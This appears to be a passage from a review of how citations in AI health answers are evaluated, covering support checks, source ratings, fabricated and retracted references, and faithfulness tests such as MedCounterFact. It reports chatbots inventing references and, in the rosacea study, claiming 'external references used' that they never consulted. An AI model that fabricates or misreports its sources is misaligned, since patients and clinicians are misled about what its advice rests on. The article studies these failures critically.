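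In a second check, doctors reviewed 110 statements that the judge had marked as unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with search, and confirmed that 105 were unsupported. The judge's "unsupported" marks were therefore seldom wrong in this sample, but the sample included only statements with that mark, so it couldn't show how often the judge marked unsupported statements as supported.

### Checking the quotation beside the claim

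A reader given only a link to a long document has to find the relevant passage. Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) set 14 models a harder task than linking. They asked 222 questions using the system described earlier, in which models are given guideline sections and told to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation.

Each claim then goes through three checks. The first, coverage, is whether the claim has a citation. The second is whether the quotation appears in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and marked omissions. In the third, an LLM judge receives only the question, the claim and its verified quotations, and assesses whether the quotations support every point in the claim. The percentages below are shares of all the claims a model made, so they cannot rise from one check to the next. The last column adds claims for which the researchers later found better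 evidence.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotations fully support it | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
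| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

GPT-5 mini did best of the 14 models. Many claims from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, failed the first two checks, partly because it altered the words it was supposed to copy. Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but quoted too little. Of its 658 claims, 645 had a verbatim quotation. The quotations fully supported 244 of those claims, partly supported 399 and did not support two.

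In one answer, Opus 5 advised that a woman be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The guideline passage it quoted gave the dose and purpose but not the starting week. Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, which was by far the most common type of fault. Less often, a claim overstated the strength of the quoted recommendation, applied it to more people, or presented an association as a cause.

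The researchers then had a model search the same guideline sections for passages that would fill these gaps. It found enough evidence to fully support another 316 of Opus 5's claims, raising the share with full support to 85.1%. Most of the missing evidence was in the documents Opus 5 had read, so it had usually failed to show its evidence rather than gone beyond it.

Opus 5 also writes longer sentences, which are harder to support in full. About half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 11% of GPT-5 mini's. Length explains only part of the gap, because even among claims of fewer than 25 words, Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% and GPT-5 mini's 81%.

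When the researchers repeated the whole test twice, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Most models also scored higher when the prompt explicitly told them to quote support for every point. The ranking therefore partly reflects how each model interprets an instruction about quoting, and is not a ranking of medical knowledge.

Opus 5's 37.1% is not comparable with the roughly 70% of statements that SourceCheckup found GPT-4o's sources to support. SourceCheckup counts a short statement as supported if anything on any cited page backs it, whereas Zhang and colleagues count a whole sentence only if the words quoted beside it back every part. The 85.1% figure is closer to SourceCheckup's measure because it allows evidence from anywhere in the sections supplied, but it still applies to whole sentences.

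In other respects the newer test is easier. Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines were sure to contain the answers, and they gave every model the relevant sections. In the earlier test, GPT-4o had to find its own sources on the web. Measuring how much the models have improved would require scoring the same answers with both methods.

### Rating the source

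The checks described so far give a claim copied from a blog the same full support score as one copied from a guideline, so some researchers also rate the sources.

In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) put six common questions about surgery to nine chatbots on 20 August 2025, with and without a request for references. They collected 1,249 references and recorded each source's year, country and type, and whether it was free to read. All three are clinicians, and they then rated the quality of each source from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed closely, helped by a scoring guide they had discussed beforehand.

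ChatGPT-5 averaged 2.39, the lowest score. More than half of its references were to health information portals, news sites and blogs, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. ChatGPT-5 Think, the version that reasons before answering, averaged 4.49, and nearly half of its references were to journal articles. The paper's abstract names Perplexity Research as the best, with 4.08, but four other chatbots scored higher in the paper's results. References need separate scores for existence and quality. For example, about a third of Grok 3's references were fabricated or irrelevant, but the genuine ones averaged 4.28.

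Study type is another common basis for rating. *Utility of large language models as information tools for nursing care*, which compares ChatGPT and DeepSeek on gout, sorts cited material into clinical guidelines, systematic reviews, original research, monographs, case reports and social media. Sorting by type is quick, but it doesn't distinguish careful trials from careless ones.

Ahmed and colleagues rate evidence by how many sources support it. Their system, which answers questions from a database of facts extracted from papers and reference works, labels a fact gold if a curated reference work and a separate paper agree on it. Silver means that several papers, or several models reading them, agree, and bronze means that the fact has a single source. They equate these labels with high, moderate and low certainty in GRADE, which is questionable because agreement doesn't establish quality.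 Two small, biased studies that agree could be rated silver, while a large randomised trial that nobody has repeated could be rated bronze.

A cited source's date is easy to record but harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o cite from memory, all its references were from before 2018, so it cited no newer trials or guidelines. But an old source isn't necessarily a poor one. The 2010 pooled analysis of statin trials is still good evidence that statins work, whereas a guideline from that year would probably be out of date.

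Retraction should be checked separately. A journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind it, but the paper usually stays online, where an assistant can still quote it. For example, an answer that accurately reported the findings of the 1998 *Lancet* paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism would pass the tests for existence and support, though the journal retracted the paper in 2010. PubMed labels retracted papers, so a program could easily catch most of these citations. Sidhu and colleagues do not list retraction among their measures.

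All these ratings attach to the source alone, so they would miss what was wrong with citing the dialysis trial in the statin example.

### Finding sources that disagree

An assistant can get a perfect score for support by citing the one study that supports its answer and ignoring five that don't. To measure this selective citation, an evaluator has to look for evidence that the answer left out.

TREC, a long-running series of contests for search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included such a task in 2025. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues describe it in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. Teams received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions, along with papers already known to support them. One sentence was that stress management, such as meditation or spending an hour with dogs, can lower levels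 of the hormone cortisol. For each sentence, a system had to search 26.8 million PubMed abstracts for up to three more papers that supported it and up to three that contradicted it. If it found both, it had to list the contradicting ones first.

The systems were much better at finding papers that supported a sentence than papers that contradicted it. In the automated scoring, the best F1 score was 67.7 out of 100 for supporting papers and 15.7 for contradicting papers. Experts also read 244 of the abstracts, covering ten of the questions. By their judgement, the organisers' simple baseline was best at finding contradictions, but only about one in twelve of the papers it offered as contradicting a sentence did so.

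Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), who entered the contest for GE HealthCare, explain part of the difficulty in *Negation is Not Semantic*. Many search systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, and passages about similar topics get similar numbers. A study that links a protein to a disease and a study that finds no such link are about the same topic, so these systems struggle to tell them apart.

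The revised system uses a keyword search to retrieve 1,000 abstracts that share words with the claim. It keeps only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of", then uses a small language model to check which of those sentences contradict the claim. On a practice set of scientific claims, this approach scored 0.750 for finding contradictions, where 1 means that a correct paper always comes first. The earlier, more elaborate number-based search scored 0.023.

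In the contest, the system came second among the seven teams on contradictions, with an F1 of only 8.6. The contest and practice scores use different scales, and PubMed is far larger to search than the practice set. Some of the contest's sentences, such as one that describes cannabidiol as a chemical found in cannabis, may also have had few or no contradicting papers to find. The low scores therefore probably understate the systems' ability somewhat. Even so, evaluators can't yet rely on automated search to show that an assistant has left out opposing evidence.

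### Limits of support scores

An LLM judge that matches doctors in one study can be far too lenient in another. In a separate BioGen task, systems wrote their own answers with citations, and both experts and a judge based on Llama 3.3 assessed the support rate, which is the share of citations that support their sentences. Gupta and colleagues report both sets of results for 17 systems, and the judge's rate was higher than the experts' for all of them. The experts' rates averaged 63% and the judge's 89%. For one system, the rates were 52% and 94%. A score from a judge like this is more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many of their citations support their sentences.

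A judge that doesn't see the sources does even worse. Ahmed and colleagues had three older models, including GPT-4o mini, rate the verifiability of answers from 1 to 5. Answers with almost no usable citations averaged 4.34, nearly as high as the 4.59 for answers with real PubMed references. The judges were apparently rating how well referenced the text looked. Once they received a report on which references existed and what they were about, the first average fell to 1.38, while the second barely changed, at 4.65.

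Even with a perfect judge, the score would depend on how the evaluator counts partial support. Of the Opus 5 claims that had a verbatim quotation, 37.8% had full support and 99.7% had at least partial support. Ahmed and colleagues report 99% "claim-support agreement" for their own system, based on 200 claims that GPT-4.1 compared with the cited abstracts. The abstracts contradicted only 1% of the claims, but they directly supported just 53%, and the rest were on the same topic without stating the claim.

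Partial support also covers faults of very different importance. A missing start date for aspirin could matter to a pregnant woman, while a missing detail about how common a condition is probably wouldn't matter. SourceCheckup, MedCite and the quotation test count such faults equally, but NOHARM weights errors by how badly they could hurt the patient.

Finally, a source can fully support a claim that is false. Zhang and colleagues note that this can happen in their own test, because a guideline may be out of date. The SourceCheckup team chose to measure support partly because even experts can disagree about whether a medical claim is true. They also point out that a system could get a perfect score just by copying text from known sources, even if the answer were poor, and recommend using their scores alongside others that measure answer quality.

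## Correct conclusions that rest on fabricated or unused support

An AI health assistant can give correct treatment advice but cite a source that does not exist, that does not contain the claim attributed to it, or that contains the claim but did not influence the answer.

### Harm from bad evidence for good advice

Suppose someone with newly diagnosed high blood pressure asks whether to start with an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker. Guidelines generally accept either, so an assistant that calls both reasonable is correct. But suppose the assistant also cites an invented trial in which the ACE inhibitor prevented twice as many strokes. The person will probably choose the ACE inhibitor. If it gives them a persistent dry cough, a common side effect that the other drug seldom causes, they may put up with it for a benefit that doesn't exist.

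A fabricated citation can also discredit good advice. A patient who looks for the cited trial and can't find it may conclude that the assistant made up the advice too, and stop taking a drug they need.

A real source that doesn't support the claim can mislead people in the same ways as a fabricated one, and is harder to catch because anyone who searches for the title will find the paper. For example, an assistant might rightly recommend a statin but cite a trial as proof that statins never cause muscle problems, even though the trial didn't measure them. A patient who later develops severe muscle pain might not think to report it.

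When the source supports the claim but the model didn't use it, this patient is no worse off, since the advice and the evidence are both accurate. But a model that answers from memory and then looks for a source that agrees may keep giving the same advice after the evidence changes. After the American recommendation on aspirin changed in 2022, such a model could have kept telling people in their fifties to take it, with an accurate citation to the 2016 version. Readers can still learn from an unused source by reading it, but a citation doesn't show that the model consulted the evidence.

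### Answers and citations on a specialist exam

If a model's citations were sound whenever its answers were correct, evaluators would need to score only one of the two. Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, looked for this link in periodontology, the dental specialty that treats gum disease. They used the 331 multiple-choice questions in the American Academy of Periodontology's 2024 exam for dentists in specialist training. GPT-4.0, GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0, all well behind today's best models, answered between 78% and 87% of them correctly.

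The researchers also asked GPT-5.0 and Claude for a checkable citation for each answer, and a reviewer with specialist training looked up every one. GPT-5.0 took the exam twice, once with all the questions in a single prompt and once with one question per prompt. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of answers that would be correct but have a bad citation if correctness and citation quality were unrelated.

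| Model and format | Answers correct | Bad citations | Odds ratio for a correct answer when the citation is valid (95% interval) | Correct with a bad citation, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, one question at a time | 86.7% | 5.6% | 0.88 (0.48 to 1.64) | About 5% |
| GPT-5.0, one question at a time | 84.3% | 32.0% | 1.36 (0.38 to 4.91) | About 27% |
| GPT-5.0, all questions at once | 78.3% or 80.9% (the paper gives both) | 51.5% | 0.69 (0.37 to 1.27) | About 40% |

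Most of the bad citations were "critically wrong", a category that covers invented sources, inaccessible sources, and real sources on unrelated subjects. The figures therefore don't separate sources that did not exist from real ones that did not support the answer.

The paper's results section attributes the 32.0% to GPT-4.0, but according to its methods section, only GPT-5.0 and Claude had their citations tested. This is very likely a labelling mistake, because the percentage is based on 328 citations, the same number given elsewhere for GPT-5.0 with one question at a time.

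An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a correct answer was equally likely whether or not the citation was valid. None of the three ratios differs from 1 by more than chance could explain. Dhaimade and Henderson conclude that citation validity was independent of accuracy, but the data are too sparse to support that conclusion. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when its citation is invalid, the widest interval, from 0.38 to 4.91, is consistent with anything from 60% to 95% when its citation is valid. The other two intervals are narrower, but neither rules out a sizeable link.

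The paper may also have swapped the odds ratios for Claude and for GPT-5.0 given one question at a time. An odds ratio's interval tends to be wide when one of the groups being compared is small. Claude had only 18 bad citations, so its interval should be the widest, but the widest one is listed for this GPT-5.0 setup, which had 105.

The medical assistant CORA was much more often right when physicians found that a citation supported its answer. This is unsurprising, because a wrong answer is hard to support with a real source. The periodontology reviewer, however, was partly checking bibliographic details, which a model can get wrong on a subject it otherwise knows well.

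The exam is also an unusual test of citations. Its questions named a researcher or a study in 126 cases, which gave the model part of the reference. Only nine questions required reasoning through a clinical case. A test with more open questions about treatment might produce worse citations and a different relationship between the two scores.

Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, suggesting that the accuracy of a chatbot's references could be used to rate how much misinformation it carries. Their proposal compares different chatbots, whereas the odds ratios compare answers from the same chatbot, so both views could be right. In the periodontology exam, the three rows rank in the same order for answers as for citations, with Claude best on both. But the answer scores differ by at most 8 percentage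 points, while the citation scores differ by as much as 46. Judging these models' knowledge by their references would therefore greatly exaggerate the gap between them.

GPT-5.0's stated confidence was a more useful signal than its citations, at least when it was given one question at a time. Each extra percentage point of confidence was associated with about 13% higher odds of a correct answer. The same analysis showed no clear link for Claude, or for GPT-5.0 when it was given all the questions at once.

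### Audits of answers and references

To count correct answers with bad references, an evaluator has to score both the answer and its references in each case, then report how often each combination occurs. Two other audits from 2026 scored only the references, and the published summaries of a third give separate totals for answers and references.

For that third audit, published in BMJ Open, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. No chatbot gave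 a fully accurate reference list.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that two experts in each subject rated the answers, and that the median score for reference completeness was 40%. A real reference with missing details would also lose marks, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the references were invented.

The separate totals don't show how many answers had both sound advice and poor references. If 60% of the answers had poor references, for example, the share with both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The chatbots are also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Grok 2 and Meta AI with Llama 3.3. Most people don't word their questions to mislead, so even these chatbots probably gave problematic answers less than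 half the time in ordinary use.

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) scored only references. They turned 70 recommendations from four American orthopaedic guidelines into questions about treatment, and five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references, of which 7.1% were fabricated. 49.3% were correct in all seven details checked, and only 28 answers had an error-free reference list. Some titles blended those of two similarly named studies, and some identifiers were wrong by one digit.

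The students did not score the treatment advice or check whether the cited papers supported it. Bernstein and colleagues therefore call the 49.3% an upper limit on how reliable the citations were. In one respect that limit is too low, because a reference with a wrong page number can still lead a reader to a paper that supports the claim. The 7.1% may be slightly too high, because it includes any study that PubMed doesn't index.

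*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) is the other audit of references alone. It covers neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with conditions such as strokes and brain injuries. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten recent papers on each of ten topics, with web search turned off. Two experts checked the 300 references without knowing which model had produced them. They found errors in 55.0% of the references, and 28.3% of all the references were completely fabricated. The fabrication rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

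The models left out the identifier in 54% of the fabricated references and 26% of the others, so a missing identifier is a weak warning sign. Three of the fabricated references had a working identifier, so they would pass a simple lookup.

Fabrication was about four times as common here as in the orthopaedic audit. A likely reason is that ChatGPT-5 could search the web in the orthopaedic audit, although Bernstein and colleagues did not record when it did. The models, subjects and prompts also differed. Neither audit can show how often a patient would get good advice with a fabricated reference.

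### Citations attached afterwards

Whether a model used the sources it cites depends partly on how the software produces the citations. In the simplest design, which the MedCite researchers used with GPT-4o, the model writes the whole answer and a program then searches for matching sources. In another, the model reads documents before it answers, but the program still finds the citations in a separate search afterwards. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations from either design can't reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

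A chatbot user can produce the same result by asking for sources after reading the answer. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) did this when they compared ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 questions that people had posted online about rosacea, a chronic skin condition of the face. They used the free versions in December 2025, without web search, and after each answer asked for citations to "the specific external references used".

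The chatbots had no search and therefore no external references, so an accurate reply would have been that the answer came from training. They nevertheless supplied 298 references: 152 from ChatGPT, 103 from DeepSeek and 43 from Claude.

In a study by Uçar and colleagues, a dermatologist who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer rated its accuracy, and another researcher looked up the references. ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers were more accurate than Claude's, and the chatbots differed in how often they invented references. Even the real references were not sources for the answers in the ordinary sense, because at most some of those papers, or descriptions of them, were in the models' training data.

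Many assistants now use a third design, in which the model reads retrieved documents and cites them as it writes. These citations may or may not reflect what the model used. Wallat and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it general-knowledge questions and passages from Wikipedia.

When the model cited a passage for a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", the researchers added only that phrase to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave no information about penguins, so it was not a good reason to cite the altered passage. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen that passage at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for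 something else.

Wallat and colleagues altered a passage to attract a citation, and the model cited it 57% of the time. They describe this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which is too strong, because the share of ordinary citations that the model added after forming its answer could be much lower.

The result suggests that the model often chose its citations by matching words, but it doesn't establish that the answers came from memory, because a model could use the right passage and then cite the wrong one. The researchers note that adding text might change how the model reaches its answer. They tested only one model and asked no medical questions, so the percentages are not estimates for today's health assistants.

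### Deleting the clues a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether medical answers depend on the reasons that models give for them. They took 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and six models, including GPT-4o mini and Google's MedGemma. None was among the strongest available in 2026. Each model answered the question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score for each question was:

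score = listed concepts whose deletion changed the answer ÷ all listed concepts

In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o mini correctly linked these to a genetic condition that lowers parathyroid hormone, and listed five concepts. Deleting the facial features did not change its answer, but deleting the heart defect did. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, which gave a score of 0.60.

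These concepts are facts about the patient, not published studies, so the test provides little direct evidence about citations. But it does address the same problem of whether the support a model gives for a correct answer had any influence on that answer.

Across all questions and models, only 23.3% of deletions changed the answer. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox". They suggest that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as a familiar pattern in exam questions, and then explain it in plausible clinical language.

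But models that use their clues properly could produce the same result. A man might have crushing chest pain, a typical change on his heart tracing and raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Deleting any one of these findings leaves two that still point to a heart attack. A model that relied on all three would therefore score zero, as would a good cardiologist. A wrong answer is more likely to depend on a single misleading clue, so deleting that clue would change the answer.

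The scores were lowest on easy questions, which the researchers defined as those that most of the models answered correctly. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. This fits the idea that correct answers have several clues behind them, because a question with many clues is usually easier. But it also fits the researchers' explanation, since easy questions may offer more shortcuts, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

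Deleting all the listed clues together would be a better test. A model that relied on them should then change its answer or say that it can't tell, while one that used a shortcut might give the same answer. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion can leave redundant clues in place, and they list removing several concepts at once as future work.

Models also sometimes change their answers for no good reason. In a separate part of the study, the researchers reworded each question while trying to keep every clinical detail. Averaged across the six models, rewording changed the answer a little over a fifth of the time, almost as often as deleting a concept did. The altered wording therefore probably caused some of the changes after a deletion. This instability could also explain part of the gap between right and wrong answers, since an unsure model is more likely both to be wrong and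 to switch.

The newborn's case may be an example. GPT-4o mini's answer seemed to depend on three concepts, including the genetic condition, which was the model's own diagnosis, and low parathyroid hormone, which was its answer. Neither appears among the findings in the paper's summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

The paper also compares the reasons that different models gave. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they listed overlapped by only 8.8% on average. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average overlap between its own lists was also low, between 3% and 14%. Bolla and colleagues warn that agreement between models can hide different reasoning. That may be true, but much of the difference between models may be variation in which clues they happened to list and how they worded them.

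### Right judgements with the wrong sentences

A deletion test looks for clues that an answer depends on, but researchers can also test whether a model can point to the evidence that experts used. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, did this for risk of bias, the danger that a flaw in a trial has distorted its result. For example, patients who know which treatment they are getting may report their symptoms differently. Reviewers judge this risk before deciding how far to trust a trial, and under an older version of Cochrane's method they also quote the sentences that justify each judgement.

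The researchers gave ten models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, short extracts from trial reports. Each model had to pick out the relevant sentences and judge the risk. The researchers then measured how well its sentences matched the experts':

overlap = sentences that both picked ÷ sentences that either picked

Huang and colleagues treated any overlap below 0.8 as weak evidence. Between 51% and 72% of the judgements with weak evidence were still right, depending on the model. The researchers call these correct judgements "blind guesses" and take them as a sign that the models relied on what they had learned in training.

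Many of the judgements counted as blind guesses were probably not blind. If the experts marked one sentence and the model picked that sentence and one other, the overlap is only 0.5, so the judgement counts as a guess even though the model found the right evidence. Blind guesses made up 46.5% of all Gemini 3 Flash's judgements with a cut-off of 0.9, but only 3.1% with a cut-off of 0.1, which counts only answers whose evidence had almost no overlap with the experts' choice.

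Sentences the experts didn't mark can also be reasonable evidence. In the paper's example of a blind guess, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to judge whether missing data could have biased a trial of treatments for a blistering skin disease. It correctly answered that the risk was low, and picked two sentences about how the researchers had analysed the patients and filled in missing data. The experts had marked a sentence about how many patients the trial planned to recruit. The model's sentences seem at least as relevant. In another experiment, a model was right 61.4% of the time when it saw only the experts' sentences and 64.2% when it saw the whole extract, so the marked sentences probably left out some useful context.

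There is better evidence that the models' choice of sentences mattered. For all ten models, the average overlap between their chosen sentences and the experts' was higher when the model's judgement was right (0.59 to 0.69) than when it was wrong (0.42 to 0.52).

A model can still score well on this test by guessing, because one answer is correct so often. Judging from the paper's accuracy figures, "low risk" was the correct judgement for about 72% of the extracts. A program that always answered "low risk" would have been right more often than the model that scored 64.2%. A benchmark of treatment questions could have the same weakness if the right answer were nearly always to take the drug. A model could score well by recommending every drug, even when its citations didn't support the recommendations.

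## Well-supported answers that are wrong

An answer can cite real sources accurately and still be wrong, as when the assistant in the statin example relied on a dialysis trial. This can also happen when a source is weak, outdated or retracted, when the assistant leaves out conflicting studies, or when it bases advice on a finding that doesn't justify it.

### Outdated and retracted sources

Sacituzumab govitecan is a drug for advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. US regulators approved it for this cancer in 2021 because it shrank tumours in about a quarter of patients in a trial with no comparison group. A larger randomised trial then failed to show that patients lived longer on it than on chemotherapy, and the manufacturer withdrew it for this cancer in 2024. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes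 how a model with outdated knowledge could recall the early response rate and a 2024 European recommendation to consider the drug, but omit the later trial and the withdrawal. Every citation in such an answer could be accurate, yet the patient might believe that the drug had been proved to prolong life, and put off a better treatment or a clinical trial.

A model can still give a wrong answer when it has the newer source. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations. They gave 14 models each old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline and asked them to write the new recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers, but only 91.6% were clinically correct and 77.9% included the whole change.

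Answers that miss part of a change in advice are often still clinically correct. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically incorrect. Only one complete answer was clinically incorrect. Outdated advice also explains only some of the models' errors. Of the answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, 19.8% were clinically incorrect, but only 5.9% kept outdated content and 4.5% mixed old and new advice, so at least about 47% of its errors had some other cause. GPT-5 both extracted the changes and graded most of the answers, though it agreed with the clinicians on correctness about 90% of the time.

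Retracted papers are a simpler case, but some AI tools still include them without a warning. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools in the summer of 2025 by asking for overviews of the topics of 15 retracted articles. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning for two of the 15 topics, ChatGPT 5 for three, and SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, for eight.

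Another study, *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three models one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. The questions closely followed the papers' content, so answers to everyday questions would probably rely on retracted work less often. DeepSeek's figure may be low because the model failed to find the papers, rather than because it recognised the retractions.

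These failures occur partly because retracted papers remain in AI training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that 48% of the retracted health and biology papers it searched for are in peS2o, an open collection of scientific papers. For 79% of a checked sample of retracted papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted does not replace looking it up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted articles, and each incorrectly classified more than 80% of them as not retracted.

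### Studies left out or counted twice

Suppose an older person asks whether a large yearly dose of vitamin D would prevent falls. An assistant could answer yes and accurately cite a trial in which people who took vitamin D with calcium fell less often. But in a trial of a high yearly dose, people who took vitamin D fell more often. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of results to test whether models take opposing evidence into account.

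Chatbots commonly leave out relevant studies. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put 20 questions from Cochrane reviews published in 2026 to three chatbots and asked for answers supported by primary clinical studies. On average, a response cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. The average was 63.1% for GPT-5.5, 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Responses to a simulated patient cited 36.1%, compared with 42.8% for responses to a simulated researcher.

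These figures don't show that the chatbots hid contrary results, and a reasonable answer needn't cite every trial. The chatbots favoured large trials, which are usually more reliable than small ones. Each doubling in the number of participants raised the odds of a citation by 50%, so the studies the chatbots missed probably held less than 61% of the evidence. Omitting a study is riskiest when it contradicts the cited studies or covers a dose or group of patients that they don't.

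An assistant can also make evidence look stronger than it is by counting one trial twice. Researchers often publish several papers from a single trial. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial of erenumab, a migraine drug, and asked which of two other papers came from a different trial. The model was right all ten times. In separate calls, they gave it the main report and a later paper from the same trial and asked it to weigh the evidence. It marked the later paper as independent confirmation all five times.

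GPT-5.5 made the same mistake with trials of an asthma drug and a kidney disease treatment. On two further topics it made the mistake in four of five calls, but not when it was told to group papers by trial. Five topics are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the mistake would undermine any rating based on how many papers agree, such as the "silver" label in Ahmed and colleagues' database.

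### Different patients and unwarranted advice

Olaparib slows some ovarian cancers. In another of Krishna and colleagues' tests, the claim is about giving it after a patient's first course of chemotherapy, but the added evidence comes from patients whose cancer had already returned. An assistant could easily report that positive result accurately, but the result doesn't show that the drug works after the first course. At that point in treatment, olaparib on its own is an established option mainly for patients with a BRCA mutation. An assistant that relied on the trial in patients with returning cancer might recommend it to someone without the mutation.

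A model can also base advice on a study that didn't examine it. In an evaluation reported in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. Its source was a study of how the body processes ibuprofen. The participants had taken 400 mg, but the study did not examine which dose was safest.

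A strict entailment check would catch this error, because the study doesn't state the claim. A judge that gave credit for partial support might miss it. Even a strict check would pass the cited claim if the assistant had written, with a citation, that researchers gave participants 400 mg, and then recommended 400 mg as the safest dose in a separate, uncited sentence.

### Trial reports with the treatment replaced

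Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how models respond when the evidence itself is implausible. They started from MedEvidence, the benchmark based on Cochrane reviews, and kept the 203 questions that had a clear answer. In each question and its trial reports, they had GPT-5 mini replace the treatment with something else and leave the rest of the text, including the results, unchanged. They used four kinds of replacement:

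- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- an unrelated medical treatment, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illicit drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

The resulting test, MedCounterFact, has 809 items, because GPT-5 mini refused to write three of the poison versions.

Mo and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three Llama models. The possible answers were that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that the effect was uncertain. They recorded how often each model answered "uncertain" and how often it gave the answer that was correct for the original treatment, which they called "evidence adherence". This is the same as accuracy on the unaltered questions, but on the altered ones a high score means that the model accepted the reports at face value.

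When the models saw only the question, they answered "uncertain" more often about the replacements than about the real treatments. Once they had the altered reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, and none refused. Telling a model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.

Another prompt told the models to question whether the evidence was plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if it seemed implausible. This helped slightly, but even with this prompt, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Larger models and models trained to reason did no better than others.

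The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the problem. When the models had the altered reports, up to 80% of their responses about poisons gave no sign that anything was odd. Some responses explained the oddity away. For example, one suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat and possibly absorbable material. A few objected, including one that pointed out that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article's findings.

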